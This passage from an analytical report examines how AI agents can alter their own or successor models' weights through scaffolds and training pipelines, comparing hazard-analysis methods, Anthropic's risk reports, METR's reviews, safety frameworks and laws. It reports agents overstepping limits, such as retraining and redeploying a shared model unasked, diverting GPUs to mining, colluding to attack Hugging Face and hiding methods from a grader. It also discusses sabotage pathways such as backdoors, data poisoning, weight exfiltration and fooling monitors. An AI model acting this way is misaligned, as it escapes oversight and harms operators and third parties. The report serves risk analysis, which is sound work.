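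A more serious difficulty is deciding whether the agent did anything wrong. Irregular had given it the technical access it used, and the request described an outcome without limiting the method. A human engineer might also have fine-tuned the model, though a sensible one would have asked before replacing a checkpoint that other services used. The experiment shows an agent interpreting a broad request broadly. To test whether it would defy a ban, the experiment would have to be run with instructions that forbid any change to the model.

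This ambiguity also makes the result relevant to escalation. People usually give agents goals rather than lists of permitted steps, and "fix the wrong answers" doesn't specify whether the model is part of the system to be fixed. According to Irregular, training and deployment may each be legitimate engineering actions, but combining them can cause persistent changes that nobody separately authorised. It recommends controls on both the decision to modify a model and the approval of the modified model.

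Irregular has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells security work. Tech Trenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies* reports that the company, formerly called Pattern Labs, raised $80 million in September 2025 and that several leading AI developers cite its evaluations in their system cards. A problem with its test environments gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta unintended internet access. These are reasons for another group to repeat the experiment, but they don't suggest how an agent could have fine-tuned a model by accident. The model's weights are open, so another group shouldn't need Irregular's cooperation.

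Even if every detail is correct, the experiment isn't evidence that the agent wanted to improve itself. The task gave it sufficient reason to train the model, and the effect on its own weights was a by-product of the repair. The new checkpoint was meant to be better at kelp, which the coding agent didn't need for its own work, and the narrow training could have made it a worse programmer.

This kind of escalation would be hard to catch by searching an agent's logs for talk of self-improvement or secret plans. The logs could contain only a diagnosis, a dataset, a training command and a message that the queries now work. The agent only has to recognise that the weights are causing a problem and be able to change them. Unlike deliberate self-modification, this doesn't require the agent to have any view about what its future instances should be like.

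More capable agents may take this route more often, because they are more likely to diagnose the problem correctly and to think of training as the remedy. They might also recognise that they need permission to replace a shared model. Irregular's results support the idea that more capable agents propose training more often, since capable models suggested fine-tuning without a hint. The results don't show whether more capable agents are also more careful about deployment.

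### Agents that exceeded their scope for other reasons

Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* reports that critics had often dismissed experiments like this as too contrived to predict what models would do in the real world. Several incidents have since made that criticism harder to defend as a general rule. In these incidents, agents took actions outside their assignments but did not change their own weights.

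One case occurred during the training of ROME, an agent model from researchers associated with Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper on ROME, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred, and the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic matched episodes in which the agent was running code.

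*Let It Flow* describes an agent that opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and diverted graphics processors from training to mining cryptocurrency. The task prompts did not ask for either action, and the tasks did not require them. The paper calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of using tools during reinforcement learning.

That explanation is incomplete, because an instrumental action helps to achieve some goal and the paper doesn't identify a goal that mining served. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* presents the mining as a way to pursue a higher reward, but also says that its trigger is unclear and that the training data may have included examples of mining. The paper shows that such behaviour can occur, but doesn't report how often it did.

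The researchers were training ROME throughout this period, so its weights were changing. The agent diverted computing power from the training, which might have slowed it, but there is no report that the agent tried to influence what it learned. The researchers later created examples of safe behaviour in similar situations and added them to the training data.

ROME's agent used training hardware for a purpose nobody had assigned, so a company that gives an agent a GPU for one task may be wrong to assume that the agent will use it only for that task. Other agents have shown that they can run fine-tuning jobs on such hardware. Nobody has reported an agent diverting a GPU to train its own replacement.

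The largest incident was in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* summarises the later investigations by OpenAI and two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a shared channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

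METR's August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, concluded that the agents' main motive for the attack seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked. Early accounts had suggested that they wanted an answer key. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, but within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to get the answer to any of them. They then spent days trying to disguise how they had got the answers because they believed the grader would check their method. OpenAI's grader didn't check this, so the extra work didn't improve their scores.

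The agents in this case knew the attack fell outside their assignment. Some pointed this out and joined anyway, while a few refused. This is better evidence of agents disregarding a limit than Irregular's experiment, since Irregular's agent was not told to leave the model alone. It is weaker evidence about weight changes, because the agents were trying to affect the assessment of their work rather than the model behind it.

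Their concern with grading still matters for the routes through the training pipeline, because tampering with a score there can affect later weights. In the July incident, however, the scores were from an evaluation, and the accounts of the attack don't describe any effect on a model's training.

Most of this evidence comes from unusual conditions. Understanding AI notes that many of the models had their normal cybersecurity guardrails switched off, and hacking tests reward them for finding ways around obstacles. According to The Decoder, AISI interpreted the deception in its test as a by-product of agents trying to follow instructions. An agent that fixes software for a company has a different task and usually keeps its guardrails, so the rates from these tests don't apply to it.

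Agents do commit small violations in ordinary work. Tech Trenches describes a coding agent that uploaded changes to a shared repository without asking. The developer wrote a rule against this, in capital letters, in a file the agent read at the start of every session, but the agent later did it again. The developer blames himself for giving the agent permission to upload and relying on a written rule to stop it. At a company where new code automatically starts a training job, the same mistake could change a model.

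### Reports from outside the laboratory

As of late November 2026, there appears to be no public report of an agent changing its own weights unprompted outside a laboratory. In the closest published case, the experiment by Fan and colleagues, a model edited its own weights because researchers asked it to. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication of that experiment as of 26 November.

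Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* describes incidents that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have acknowledged. By the time it was written, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them. The agents broke into systems, used exposed credentials and altered outside websites, but none of these incidents involved a change to a model's weights.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that this never happens. The companies in these cases had to deal with outside victims, who needed to know and could have gone public themselves. A company that discovers an agent has retrained an internal model can restore the old checkpoint and tell nobody. A company might also never notice the change, particularly if the agent's repair worked.

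Few agents may have had the opportunity so far, because agents that call closed models can't reach those models' weights. Irregular expects setups that expose the weights to become more common as organisations run capable open-weight models themselves to save money, protect their data and keep control of their systems.

To learn how often agents change their models when they can, a company would have to count both the tasks in which an agent could have done so and the tasks in which it did. No company appears to have published such a count. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no changes in 300 independent tasks would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. A company would therefore need roughly 300 such tasks without a change before it could be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1%.

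## Why hazard analyses that separate the levels miss these routes

Until a company has such a count, it has to estimate the risk through a hazard analysis, a systematic search of its own system for ways it could cause harm. An analysis that searches one level at a time can miss a route that runs through several, even if it is right about each level. This is still the obvious way to divide the work for AI agents, because different teams usually look after the scaffold, the training code and the weights.

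### An analysis by level

Suppose the bug-fixing company analyzes each level separately. Its agent is allowed to edit anything in a shared repository, which holds the cleaning tool and a list of tests for new models. Each night a training job imports the cleaning tool and fine-tunes the model. A promotion script then runs the listed tests and serves the new checkpoint if it passes. For each level, an analyst asks whether the agent can change it, whether it would, and what prevents harm, while assuming that the other levels stay the same.

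| Level | Can the agent change it? | Would it? | What prevents harm? | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Yes | Daily | The weights are frozen, and engineers can restore old files | Low |
| Code | Yes, in the shared repository | Often | Unit tests | Low |
| Weight | No, it can't write to them | Probably not | Promotion tests | Very low |
| Successor | No, it can't start training jobs | Probably not | Promotion tests | Very low |

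Each answer seems reasonable, but both "no" answers are about direct permission. A search for everything the agent could reach would have changed both to "yes" because of the cleaning tool.

The promotion tests are a weaker safeguard than they look, because the agent can edit the list of tests and so remove a protection on the weights by changing code. The analyst had no reason to notice this, because the analysis assumed that the code would stay the same. The scaffold row has a similar flaw, since it lists frozen weights as a protection, but the weights are frozen only if the rest of the table is right.

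Something like this has happened at Anthropic, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's latest assessment. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, even though those checks should limit an agent whatever its instructions contain. The company found out because one sub-agent deleted a large number of jobs; its automated monitoring didn't cover that employee's agents. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm it.

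An analysis by level also tends to rate an edit by its immediate effect. Let $A$ be the event that the agent makes a bad edit to the repository this quarter, and $B$ the event that the company serves a damaged model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $P(A) = 0.05$, and that a damaged model reaches users 1% of the time without a bad edit and 60% of the time with one. The analyst who assumes that the code stays the same will put the risk of $B$ at 0.01. The true figure is

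$$P(B) = 0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.95 \times 0.01 = 0.0395$$

If cleaning up a bad edit costs \$10,000 and a damaged model costs \$1 million, analyzing the levels separately gives an expected loss of \$10,500 a quarter, while the true figure is \$40,000. The estimated chance that something goes wrong is almost exactly right, at 0.06 compared with a true 0.0595. The expected loss is too low because the analysis counts a bad edit as a \$10,000 loss, when most bad edits lead to a \$1 million one.

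Separate analysis can also count the same protection several times. Suppose code review, promotion tests and log monitoring each miss one bad change in ten. If they fail independently, all three will miss the same change once in a thousand. But if all three read one settings file, and there is a 2% chance that the file is wrong and disables them, the chance of a complete miss is

$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.001 \approx 0.021$$

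or about 21 times higher. Anthropic had a real failure of this kind. From May 2025 until April 2026, as ai.rud.is recounts, one flag switched off the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests for all of its human feedback contractors. The same flag switched off the log of what those classifiers would have flagged. About 133 million exchanges took place in that time. A later search of stored transcripts found no evidence of concerning misuse, but an analyst who had listed blocking and logging as two safeguards would really have had one.

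### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), one of the oldest methods in safety engineering, also examines a system part by part. The US military published a procedure for it in 1949. The analyst lists the parts of a system, the ways each part can fail, and the effect of each failure on the whole. In a common version, the analyst scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores to decide what to fix first.

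The bug-fixing company's system might get these scores:

| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Writes a tool that crashes | The training job stops | 3 × 6 × 1 = 18 |
| Repository | Loses recent edits | Engineers redo a day's work | 4 × 1 × 2 = 8 |
| Training job | Runs out of memory | No new checkpoint | 3 × 5 × 1 = 15 |
| Promotion script | Serves a checkpoint that failed a test | Users get a worse model | 8 × 2 × 4 = 64 |

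This is useful work. The company would probably start with the promotion script and add an alarm for checkpoints that fail a test.

Suppose the agent changes the cleaning tool to discard long texts, as before. The tool runs without errors, the repository stores it, and the training job imports it. None of the tests on the list covers long documents, so the new checkpoint passes them all and the script correctly promotes it. The model is worse at reading long bug reports, but no part has failed in any of the ways the table lists.

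An analyst using FMEA could add a row for "tool discards useful data" and trace the effects as far as the users. But the analyst would already have to know that the training job imports the tool, and a list of parts doesn't prompt anyone to find that out. The usual procedure also considers one failure at a time, so it could cover a bad filter and a missing test separately, but the harm here requires both.

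### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to catch accidents in which every part works as designed. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the legs jolted as they unfolded, the sensors registered the jolt, and the software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors had detected a real movement and the software had followed its requirements, but the designers had not accounted for how the two would interact.

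An STPA analyst starts with the losses to avoid, such as serving users a worse model that nobody chose to release. Next comes a diagram of which people and programs control which others, and what information comes back to them. For each command in the diagram, the analyst considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the command to promote a checkpoint, they might be:

| The command is unsafe if the script | Example |
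|---|---|
| Doesn't give it when needed | It keeps serving a checkpoint with a known fault after a corrected one is ready |
| Gives it in the wrong circumstances | It promotes a checkpoint trained with a tool that the model team never reviewed |
| Gives it too early, too late or out of order | It promotes a checkpoint before the tests finish |
| Stops too soon or continues too long | It updates three of the five servers |

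The cleaning-tool route is in the second row. The analyst then works out how the script could come to do this. The script receives only test results, so it has no information about which code produced the checkpoint. The fault is missing information between two teams' programs, and neither program needs repair.

STPA starts from the harmful event and works backwards, so the analyst can find this gap without having thought of the agent. That is a big advantage when a system has many possible routes to the weights. But STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so the company still won't know whether to worry more about this gap or about crashes. It also depends on the diagram, and an analyst who leaves out the promotion script will miss the problem, as one using FMEA would.

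In 2025 Simon Mylius applied STPA to another group's sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for an AI agent working inside an AI company. He reported that STPA could identify causes of harm that less structured methods might miss, and proposed it as a complement to capability tests. He analyzed a hypothetical deployment, so his report is only modest evidence that STPA would help a company find more faults in a real one.

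### The cascade problem

The US government's *Trusted Network Interpretation* (1987) extended the government's standards for secure computers to networks. It describes the cascade problem mentioned earlier, in which separately approved systems can become unsafe when connected.

Suppose computer 1 holds top secret and secret files, and everyone who uses it has at least secret clearance. Computer 2 holds secret and confidential files, and its users have at least confidential clearance. Inspectors approve each computer to keep two neighbouring classes of files apart. Someone then connects the computers so they can exchange secret files, which both are allowed to hold.

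An attacker who defeats the protections on computer 1 can relabel a top secret file as secret and send it to computer 2. If the attacker also defeats the protections there, a user with only confidential clearance can read the file. The network has to keep top secret files from people with confidential clearance, a wider gap than either computer was approved to handle. The inspectors would have required stronger protection on a single computer that handled this gap, and breaking two weaker systems may be easier than breaking one stronger system.

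According to a quick test in the guidance, no cascade can occur if, for every pair of computers, their ranges of classifications either don't overlap or fit one inside the other. The ranges in this example overlap at secret and neither contains the other, so the network fails the test and needs further analysis.

The bug-fixing company's approvals overlap in a similar way. It authorized the agent to change shared tools, and it authorized the training job to turn shared tools and data into weights. The repository connects the two, just as secret files connect the computers. Together, the approvals allow changes to the scaffold to reach the weights, and nobody assessed that route. It may be even easier to take than the route between the computers, because the agent doesn't need to defeat either system's protections.

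### One channel at a time

Research on agents that change themselves often separates the levels too. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow as four separate channels. They call it *misevolution* when an agent's attempts to improve itself lead to undesirable or harmful results.

"Your Agent May Misevolve" reports that self-evolving agents often change in unintended and harmful ways, even when built on leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents became less safe as they accumulated memories of past tasks, and they introduced security weaknesses when they created and reused tools. The memory result is evidence against analysing the levels separately. Memory is part of the scaffold, but as it grows it can weaken safe behaviour that the model learned in training, even though the weights stay the same. An analyst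 who attributed that behaviour to the weights alone, and so tested the checkpoint with an empty memory, would miss this.

Testing the channels one at a time doesn't cover routes in which one channel feeds another. If an agent writes a flawed tool, uses it to collect training examples and then trains its model on them, a test of tools would end before the training, and a test of training might start from a clean dataset. Separate tests were still a sensible way to begin, because they let researchers attribute a change in behaviour to one cause. They also need only five versions of an agent, including an unmodified one, while testing every combination of four channels takes $2^4 = 16$.

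### How Anthropic's risk reports handle combinations

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed hazard analyses of AI models, and it organises them by "pathway", a sequence of events that could lead to severe harm. A pilot report on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) describes, for each pathway, how much reassurance came from the model's capabilities, its tendencies and the company's ability to detect bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has a section on each of four kinds of catastrophic risk. The section on sabotage covers eight pathways, and a final section covers matters that affect all four risks, such as the acceleration of AI development.

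Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) applies the method to Claude Mythos Preview. It estimates separately whether the model would attempt a harmful action and whether the attempt would succeed, then combines the two estimates for six pathways inside the company. It also rates how much reassurance each factor provides.

| Pathway | Model unlikely to try | Monitoring | Strongest other factor |
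|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, a little at a time | Moderate | Weak | Staff check the results (moderate) |
| Sabotaging selected safety research | Moderate | Moderate | Staff check the results (weak) |
| Leaving backdoors in code for later models | Moderate | Moderate | Other security measures (moderate) |
| Poisoning later models' training data | Moderate | Weak | Better safeguards in future (weak) |
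| Copying weights out and running independently | Moderate | Weak | Limited harm if it succeeds (moderate) |
| Running an unmonitored copy inside the company | Weak | Weak | Unlikely to use the copy for harm (moderate) |

This analysis avoids some of the errors in the bug-fixing company's table. Anthropic doesn't rely on limits on access, and acknowledges that they can't rule out any of the six pathways. The backdoor and poisoning pathways cross levels, since each leads from a current model's work to a later model or to the systems around it. The analysis also includes the later harm from a backdoor, which is that future models could use it to pursue the other pathways.

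Combinations within a pathway get less attention. Anthropic argues that poisoning would need more data than one session can produce, unless the model also did something like putting a malicious system prompt into a widely used internal tool. Such a prompt would be a route from the scaffold to a later model's weights. In the update, Anthropic relies on the safeguards for the earlier pathways, including monitoring and code review, to address this route. This is a good answer if those safeguards cover prompts as carefully as code, but Anthropic doesn't establish that in its argument.

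The update does follow one combination further, to what an unmonitored copy might do next. It names stealing weights and tampering with the monitoring system as the main remaining dangers, because after-the-fact monitoring could catch either one too late.

Some of the routes in earlier sections fall outside the analysis. It covers misaligned actions, roughly those that go against the principles Anthropic has set for Claude. It excludes honest mistakes, so the edit to the cleaning tool would not count. The poisoning pathway also excludes traits that pass to a later model because Anthropic trained it on a wide range of the earlier model's sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that such training often transfers tendencies, but expects the people who align future models to allow for it. These exclusions keep the analysis manageable, but they also mean that a "very low" rating does not cover these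 routes.

The AI commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticises the August report on similar grounds, since much of the damage in the Hugging Face attack was incidental to the agents' goals. He relays Nate Soares's point that a well-meaning AI could create a misaligned system by being careless when it starts sub-agents or trains a new model. Irregular's agent, which removed a refusal behaviour while trying to fix kelp queries, comes close to this.

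Anthropic bases much of its confidence that Mythos Preview wouldn't attempt sabotage on how the model behaved in real internal use. It says the remaining risk of unseen tendencies comes from changes in that use, such as a new internal scaffold that brings out behaviour nobody has observed. This is a small qualification for a company whose agents use the same scaffold for months, but it matters more when an agent rewrites its own scaffold, because the agent could create such a change every day.

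### What the reviewers found

The arguments against the six pathways also share much of their evidence. Every row of the table relies partly on the claim that the model is unlikely to try that pathway, and Anthropic supports this claim mainly with one set of tests and observations, its alignment assessment. If the assessment missed something, all six arguments would weaken at once. The argument against data poisoning would weaken most, because the other factors it relies on are all weak.

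METR raised this problem in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR accepted that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, and that low risk on each of the eight pathways would indicate low risk overall. But it considered the arguments for low risk on three pathways (diffuse sabotage of research, data poisoning and the sabotage of government decisions) weaker than claimed, because they relied on an alignment assessment that may not have been sensitive enough.

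METR also described how a trigger and a safeguard could interact. Anthropic had argued that a text that made one instance misbehave would have trouble spreading, because monitors watch the channels between instances. METR replied that the same text might affect the monitors too, which would make monitoring least reliable when the model was attempting something harmful. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of ordinary bad actions but only 30% of those that follow such a text. It would then miss 70% of these actions rather than 10%, so an estimate based on the ordinary rate would understate the chance of a successful attempt by a factor of seven. METR recommended using several different language models for important reviews and having people check their judgements. By August, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had two automated monitors for internal traffic, running on two versions of Claude.

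Dividing an analysis into parts can also hide a route that crosses between them. An earlier version of the Opus 4.6 report limited its conclusion to use inside the company, and METR objected that this assumed misbehaviour could not spread outside and then come back in. METR dropped the objection after Anthropic revised the report, and the April update discusses this possibility directly. Separate analysis can therefore improve if someone looks for routes that cross between the parts.

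Anthropic's February report draws a similar boundary between the four main risks. An agent that edits training code might be sabotaging a later model or helping to automate research, and the report assesses these in different sections. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the section on automated research doesn't adequately support its finding that the risk is very low.

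The August report makes the shared evidence more explicit by breaking the argument into numbered claims. The first is that models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do. As thezvi notes, Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. The numbered claims therefore show how a single error would affect the whole argument, which a table of separate pathways doesn't. Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" after the incident in AISI's cyber test. According to ai.rud.is, it did so as a precaution and maintained that its arguments probably still supported the lower rating.

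thezvi rejects the further claim that the eight pathways are enough. In his view, safeguards against eight listed dangers reveal little about an unlisted one, because the company designed them with the list in mind. Anthropic's defence is that the pathways are representative, so whatever stops them should also stop most others. That seems more plausible for general safeguards such as network monitoring than for a filter that looks for poisoned data.

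### The case for separate analysis

People can finish an analysis that separates the levels, but a complete one would take too long. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that Anthropic's pilot report took six months and information from hundreds of people to cover nine pathways. At the same pace, covering the 36 possible pairs of those pathways would take two years. There are 502 combinations of two or more pathways, and more cases still because the order of events can matter. The company would have replaced the model several times before an analysis of them all was finished.

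Separation also makes it clear who has to act. If the model team is responsible for the weights, it knows it must protect them, and its managers know whom to ask. But a finding about how a repository, a training job and a promotion script interact might go to three teams without any of them acting on it.

The best argument is that a company can block every route without knowing them all. Any route to the weights must go through a process that writes them or selects which ones to load. If the company controls all such processes, it can ignore the thousands of ways an agent might reach them. This is far easier than listing combinations, and it covers routes nobody has imagined.

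In the notation used earlier, the next weights are $W(t+1) = f(W(t), C(t))$, where $C$ is the scaffold. Separate analysis of the weights is sound if, for any two scaffolds $C$ and $C'$ that the agent could produce,

$$f(W, C) = f(W, C')$$

In other words, nothing the agent does to its scaffold makes any difference to the weights. For a real deployment, this comes down to four conditions:

1. The company has identified every process that can write weights, load an adapter or choose which model answers.
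2. None of these processes uses code, settings or data that the agent can influence.
3. The agent can't alter the checks that enforce the second condition.
4. All of this stays true after the agent has used every permission it has or can obtain.

If the company relaxes the second condition and allows reviewed edits, the equation no longer holds exactly, and the analysis of the weights is only as reliable as the review.

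When all four conditions hold, the scaffold can't affect the weights, but new weights can change what an agent does with its scaffold, as they did in Palisade's copying tests. The company should therefore analyse the weights first, and then the scaffold with the model it will use.

A company that can't meet the conditions doesn't have to study every combination either. In the example with the bad edit, the analysis by level underestimated the risk of a damaged model by

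$$P(A) \times \big[P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)\big] = 0.05 \times 0.59 = 0.0295$$

This error is small if the first event is very rare or hardly affects the second. An analyst can use rough guesses about both to discard most pairs and focus on those where a common event at one level greatly raises the risk at another. In the bug-fixing company, the agent might edit its notes file daily with little effect on the weights, while its edits to the cleaning tool are rarer but affect training directly. The guesses could be wrong, but making them requires someone to consider each pair.

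The four conditions are easiest to meet when an agent calls one fixed model from an outside provider, the agent cannot change the model setting, and the provider doesn't train on the agent's sessions. A company that trains its own models will find them much harder to meet. If it fine-tunes the next checkpoint on its agents' sessions, it fails the second condition even if no agent can edit the training code.

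## When safety frameworks and laws call for a new assessment

A hazard analysis describes a system as it was when the analysts examined it. If the bug-fixing company's agent edits a shared tool the next morning, the analysis may already be out of date, and it stays that way until something prompts the company to reassess the system. The largest AI developers have set out in voluntary safety frameworks what should prompt a new assessment, and lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have written their own rules.

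### What makes a developer look again

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires assessments mainly on a regular schedule. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's public models and some internal ones, as they stood on a date up to 30 days before publication. The policy also calls for an extra analysis between reports if Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed, or if it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. In the second case, Anthropic has 30 days from the finding to publish the analysis.

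If neither event occurs, nearly seven months could pass before a report covers a change. Suppose a report describes the models as of 1 January and appears on 31 January. The next one could appear on 31 July, and it would be the first to cover a change made on 2 January.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, ties assessments to releases instead. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment. It assesses a later version if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, *and* if the improvement could undermine the earlier case that the risk was acceptable. To decide whether a version meets these conditions, it runs a lighter check on "various checkpoints" when a post-training run finishes. The check covers factors such as the model's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks.

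OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, also centres on releases. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to publish its findings with each frontier model. The framework covers some other events, such as a change in deployment conditions that means an existing assessment no longer applies. One of its examples is letting customers fine-tune a model.

OpenAI has said this isn't enough. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published after its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company promised to revise the framework to cover training and deployment together. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework when it named Astra the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and external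 release, but there appears to be no new version of the framework.

### Thresholds for automated research

All three frameworks have thresholds for AI that does AI research. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend looks set to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if more computing and better algorithms together normally increase scale ninefold each year, they would have to increase it about 81-fold in a year.

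Version 3.4 adds that steady or slowing progress doesn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. AI systems could therefore do a great deal of the research without crossing this part of the threshold, if other sources of progress were declining at the same time. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to make measurable. In February, under an earlier version, it said that ruling out its research threshold was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

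A model reaches Google DeepMind's first level if Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress has accelerated substantially as a result. It reaches the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate research. One sign would be that OpenAI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the 2025 text left OpenAI's response to Critical capabilities largely unspecified.

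These thresholds measure how much AI contributes to research as a whole. An agent can retrain the model it runs on while falling far short of all of them, as Irregular's agent did. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned systems comes closer to covering this case, because it mentions AI systems that could manipulate how their successors are trained. But it concerns sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely, so a careless edit to a data filter would probably fall outside it.

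### Scaffolds and internal use

The frameworks do account for scaffolds in model testing. Google DeepMind tries to use "appropriate scaffolding" so that its tests reflect the systems people will probably build with the model. Under OpenAI's framework, as quoted by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, tests use the best scaffolds available at the time, and any single result counts as a lower bound because better scaffolds may follow. Google DeepMind also expects any acceleration of research to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows" rather than from a model alone. It uses this point to argue against the most burdensome protections for the weights at its first research level.

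Safety frameworks address internal use more than they once did. Anthropic's reports must cover any internal model that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. This trigger depends on how the company uses a model rather than how it trained the model. At Google DeepMind, a model that reaches a research level needs approval before high-risk internal deployment as well as before release. OpenAI's framework covers agents that only its staff use, if those agents substantially advance the capability frontier.

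This last provision could apply to a new scaffold around an old model, but only if someone at OpenAI decided that the advance was substantial. An agent that rewrites its scaffold every day may improve in steps too small for anyone to judge substantial.

### The argument for auditing the scaffold

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that the tests are reasonable but run at the wrong times. If training events trigger new assessments, an agent can rewrite its scaffold without triggering one.

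Their argument begins with an agent that keeps revising its work. Let $V(z_0)$ be the quality of the first draft, $\eta_t$ the gain in round $t$, and $B$ the best quality the agent can reach with the edits open to it. The gains can't add up to more than the room available:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le B - V(z_0)$$

So the gains must shrink towards zero. If the first draft scores 0.40 and $B$ is 0.60, the agent can improve by 0.05 at most four times. Suppose the agent can't tell whether its fixes work because a test is unreliable, so it writes a script that runs the test in isolation. It can then check edits that it previously had to guess at. If this raises $B$ to 0.80, the agent has room for four more gains of the same size without any change to its weights.

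The two assumptions mentioned earlier are that scaffold edits can enlarge the set of edits an agent can reach, and that the weights $W$ set a final limit on quality, $V^*(W)$. If both hold, an agent with frozen weights must eventually stop improving, but it could still stall for weeks and then improve suddenly. An auditor who sees shrinking gains therefore can't conclude that the agent is near its limit.

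The mathematics is simple, by the paper's own account, and it proves less than the word "criterion" might suggest. If a score has a maximum of 1, the gains must eventually shrink, whether or not the set of edits grows. Growth in the set also doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep improving, so an alarm based on it would sometimes go off needlessly.

The evidence is descriptive. Two Claude models had four rounds to fix each of 55 software bugs, and the stronger model's average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029. But the program stopped working on a bug once it was fixed, so later averages included more zeros and the remaining bugs were harder. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of code changed also tended to decline from one commit to the next. It declined in much the same way in 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools existed, so explaining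 the decline doesn't require a limit specific to AI.

The experiment that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but haven't run, would keep one model fixed and give it four scaffolds in turn:

1. No tools.
2. The ability to run tests.
3. The ability to search the code as well.
4. The ability to write new tools and keep them for later rounds.

Every scaffold would get the same tasks and the full number of rounds, even after a success. The main measure would be the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of many attempts. If that share were the same for all four scaffolds, their hypothesis would be wrong for these scaffolds, and checking only the model would miss nothing. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains with fixed weights are weak evidence that the share would go up, but the original scaffold might have solved many of the same bugs with more attempts.

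The final limit no longer holds once a scaffold edit leads to a change in the weights. If the edit leads to a fine-tuning job, $W$ becomes a new set of weights with its own limit, which may be higher or lower. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues recognise this in an appendix, with SEAL as an example. They note that SEAL's forgetting of earlier tasks is a different kind of limit, caused by one update interfering with another. Before anyone applies the final limit to an agent, someone has to establish that the agent can't change its weights.

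Their description of the frameworks fits Google DeepMind's best. They attribute to Anthropic a rule requiring reassessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of improvements after training. That rule comes from the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy and now appears only in the changelog of version 3.4. A Risk Report is now due on a schedule, whether or not Anthropic has trained anything, but the policy doesn't require a check for changes in scaffolds.

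### What the laws count as a change

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks like these served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The laws have to specify when a changed model becomes someone else's responsibility, which a company can leave vague.

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission's 2025 guidelines say that a company that modifies another provider's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original model's training. The guidelines call this an "indicative criterion", so it is a rule of thumb. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

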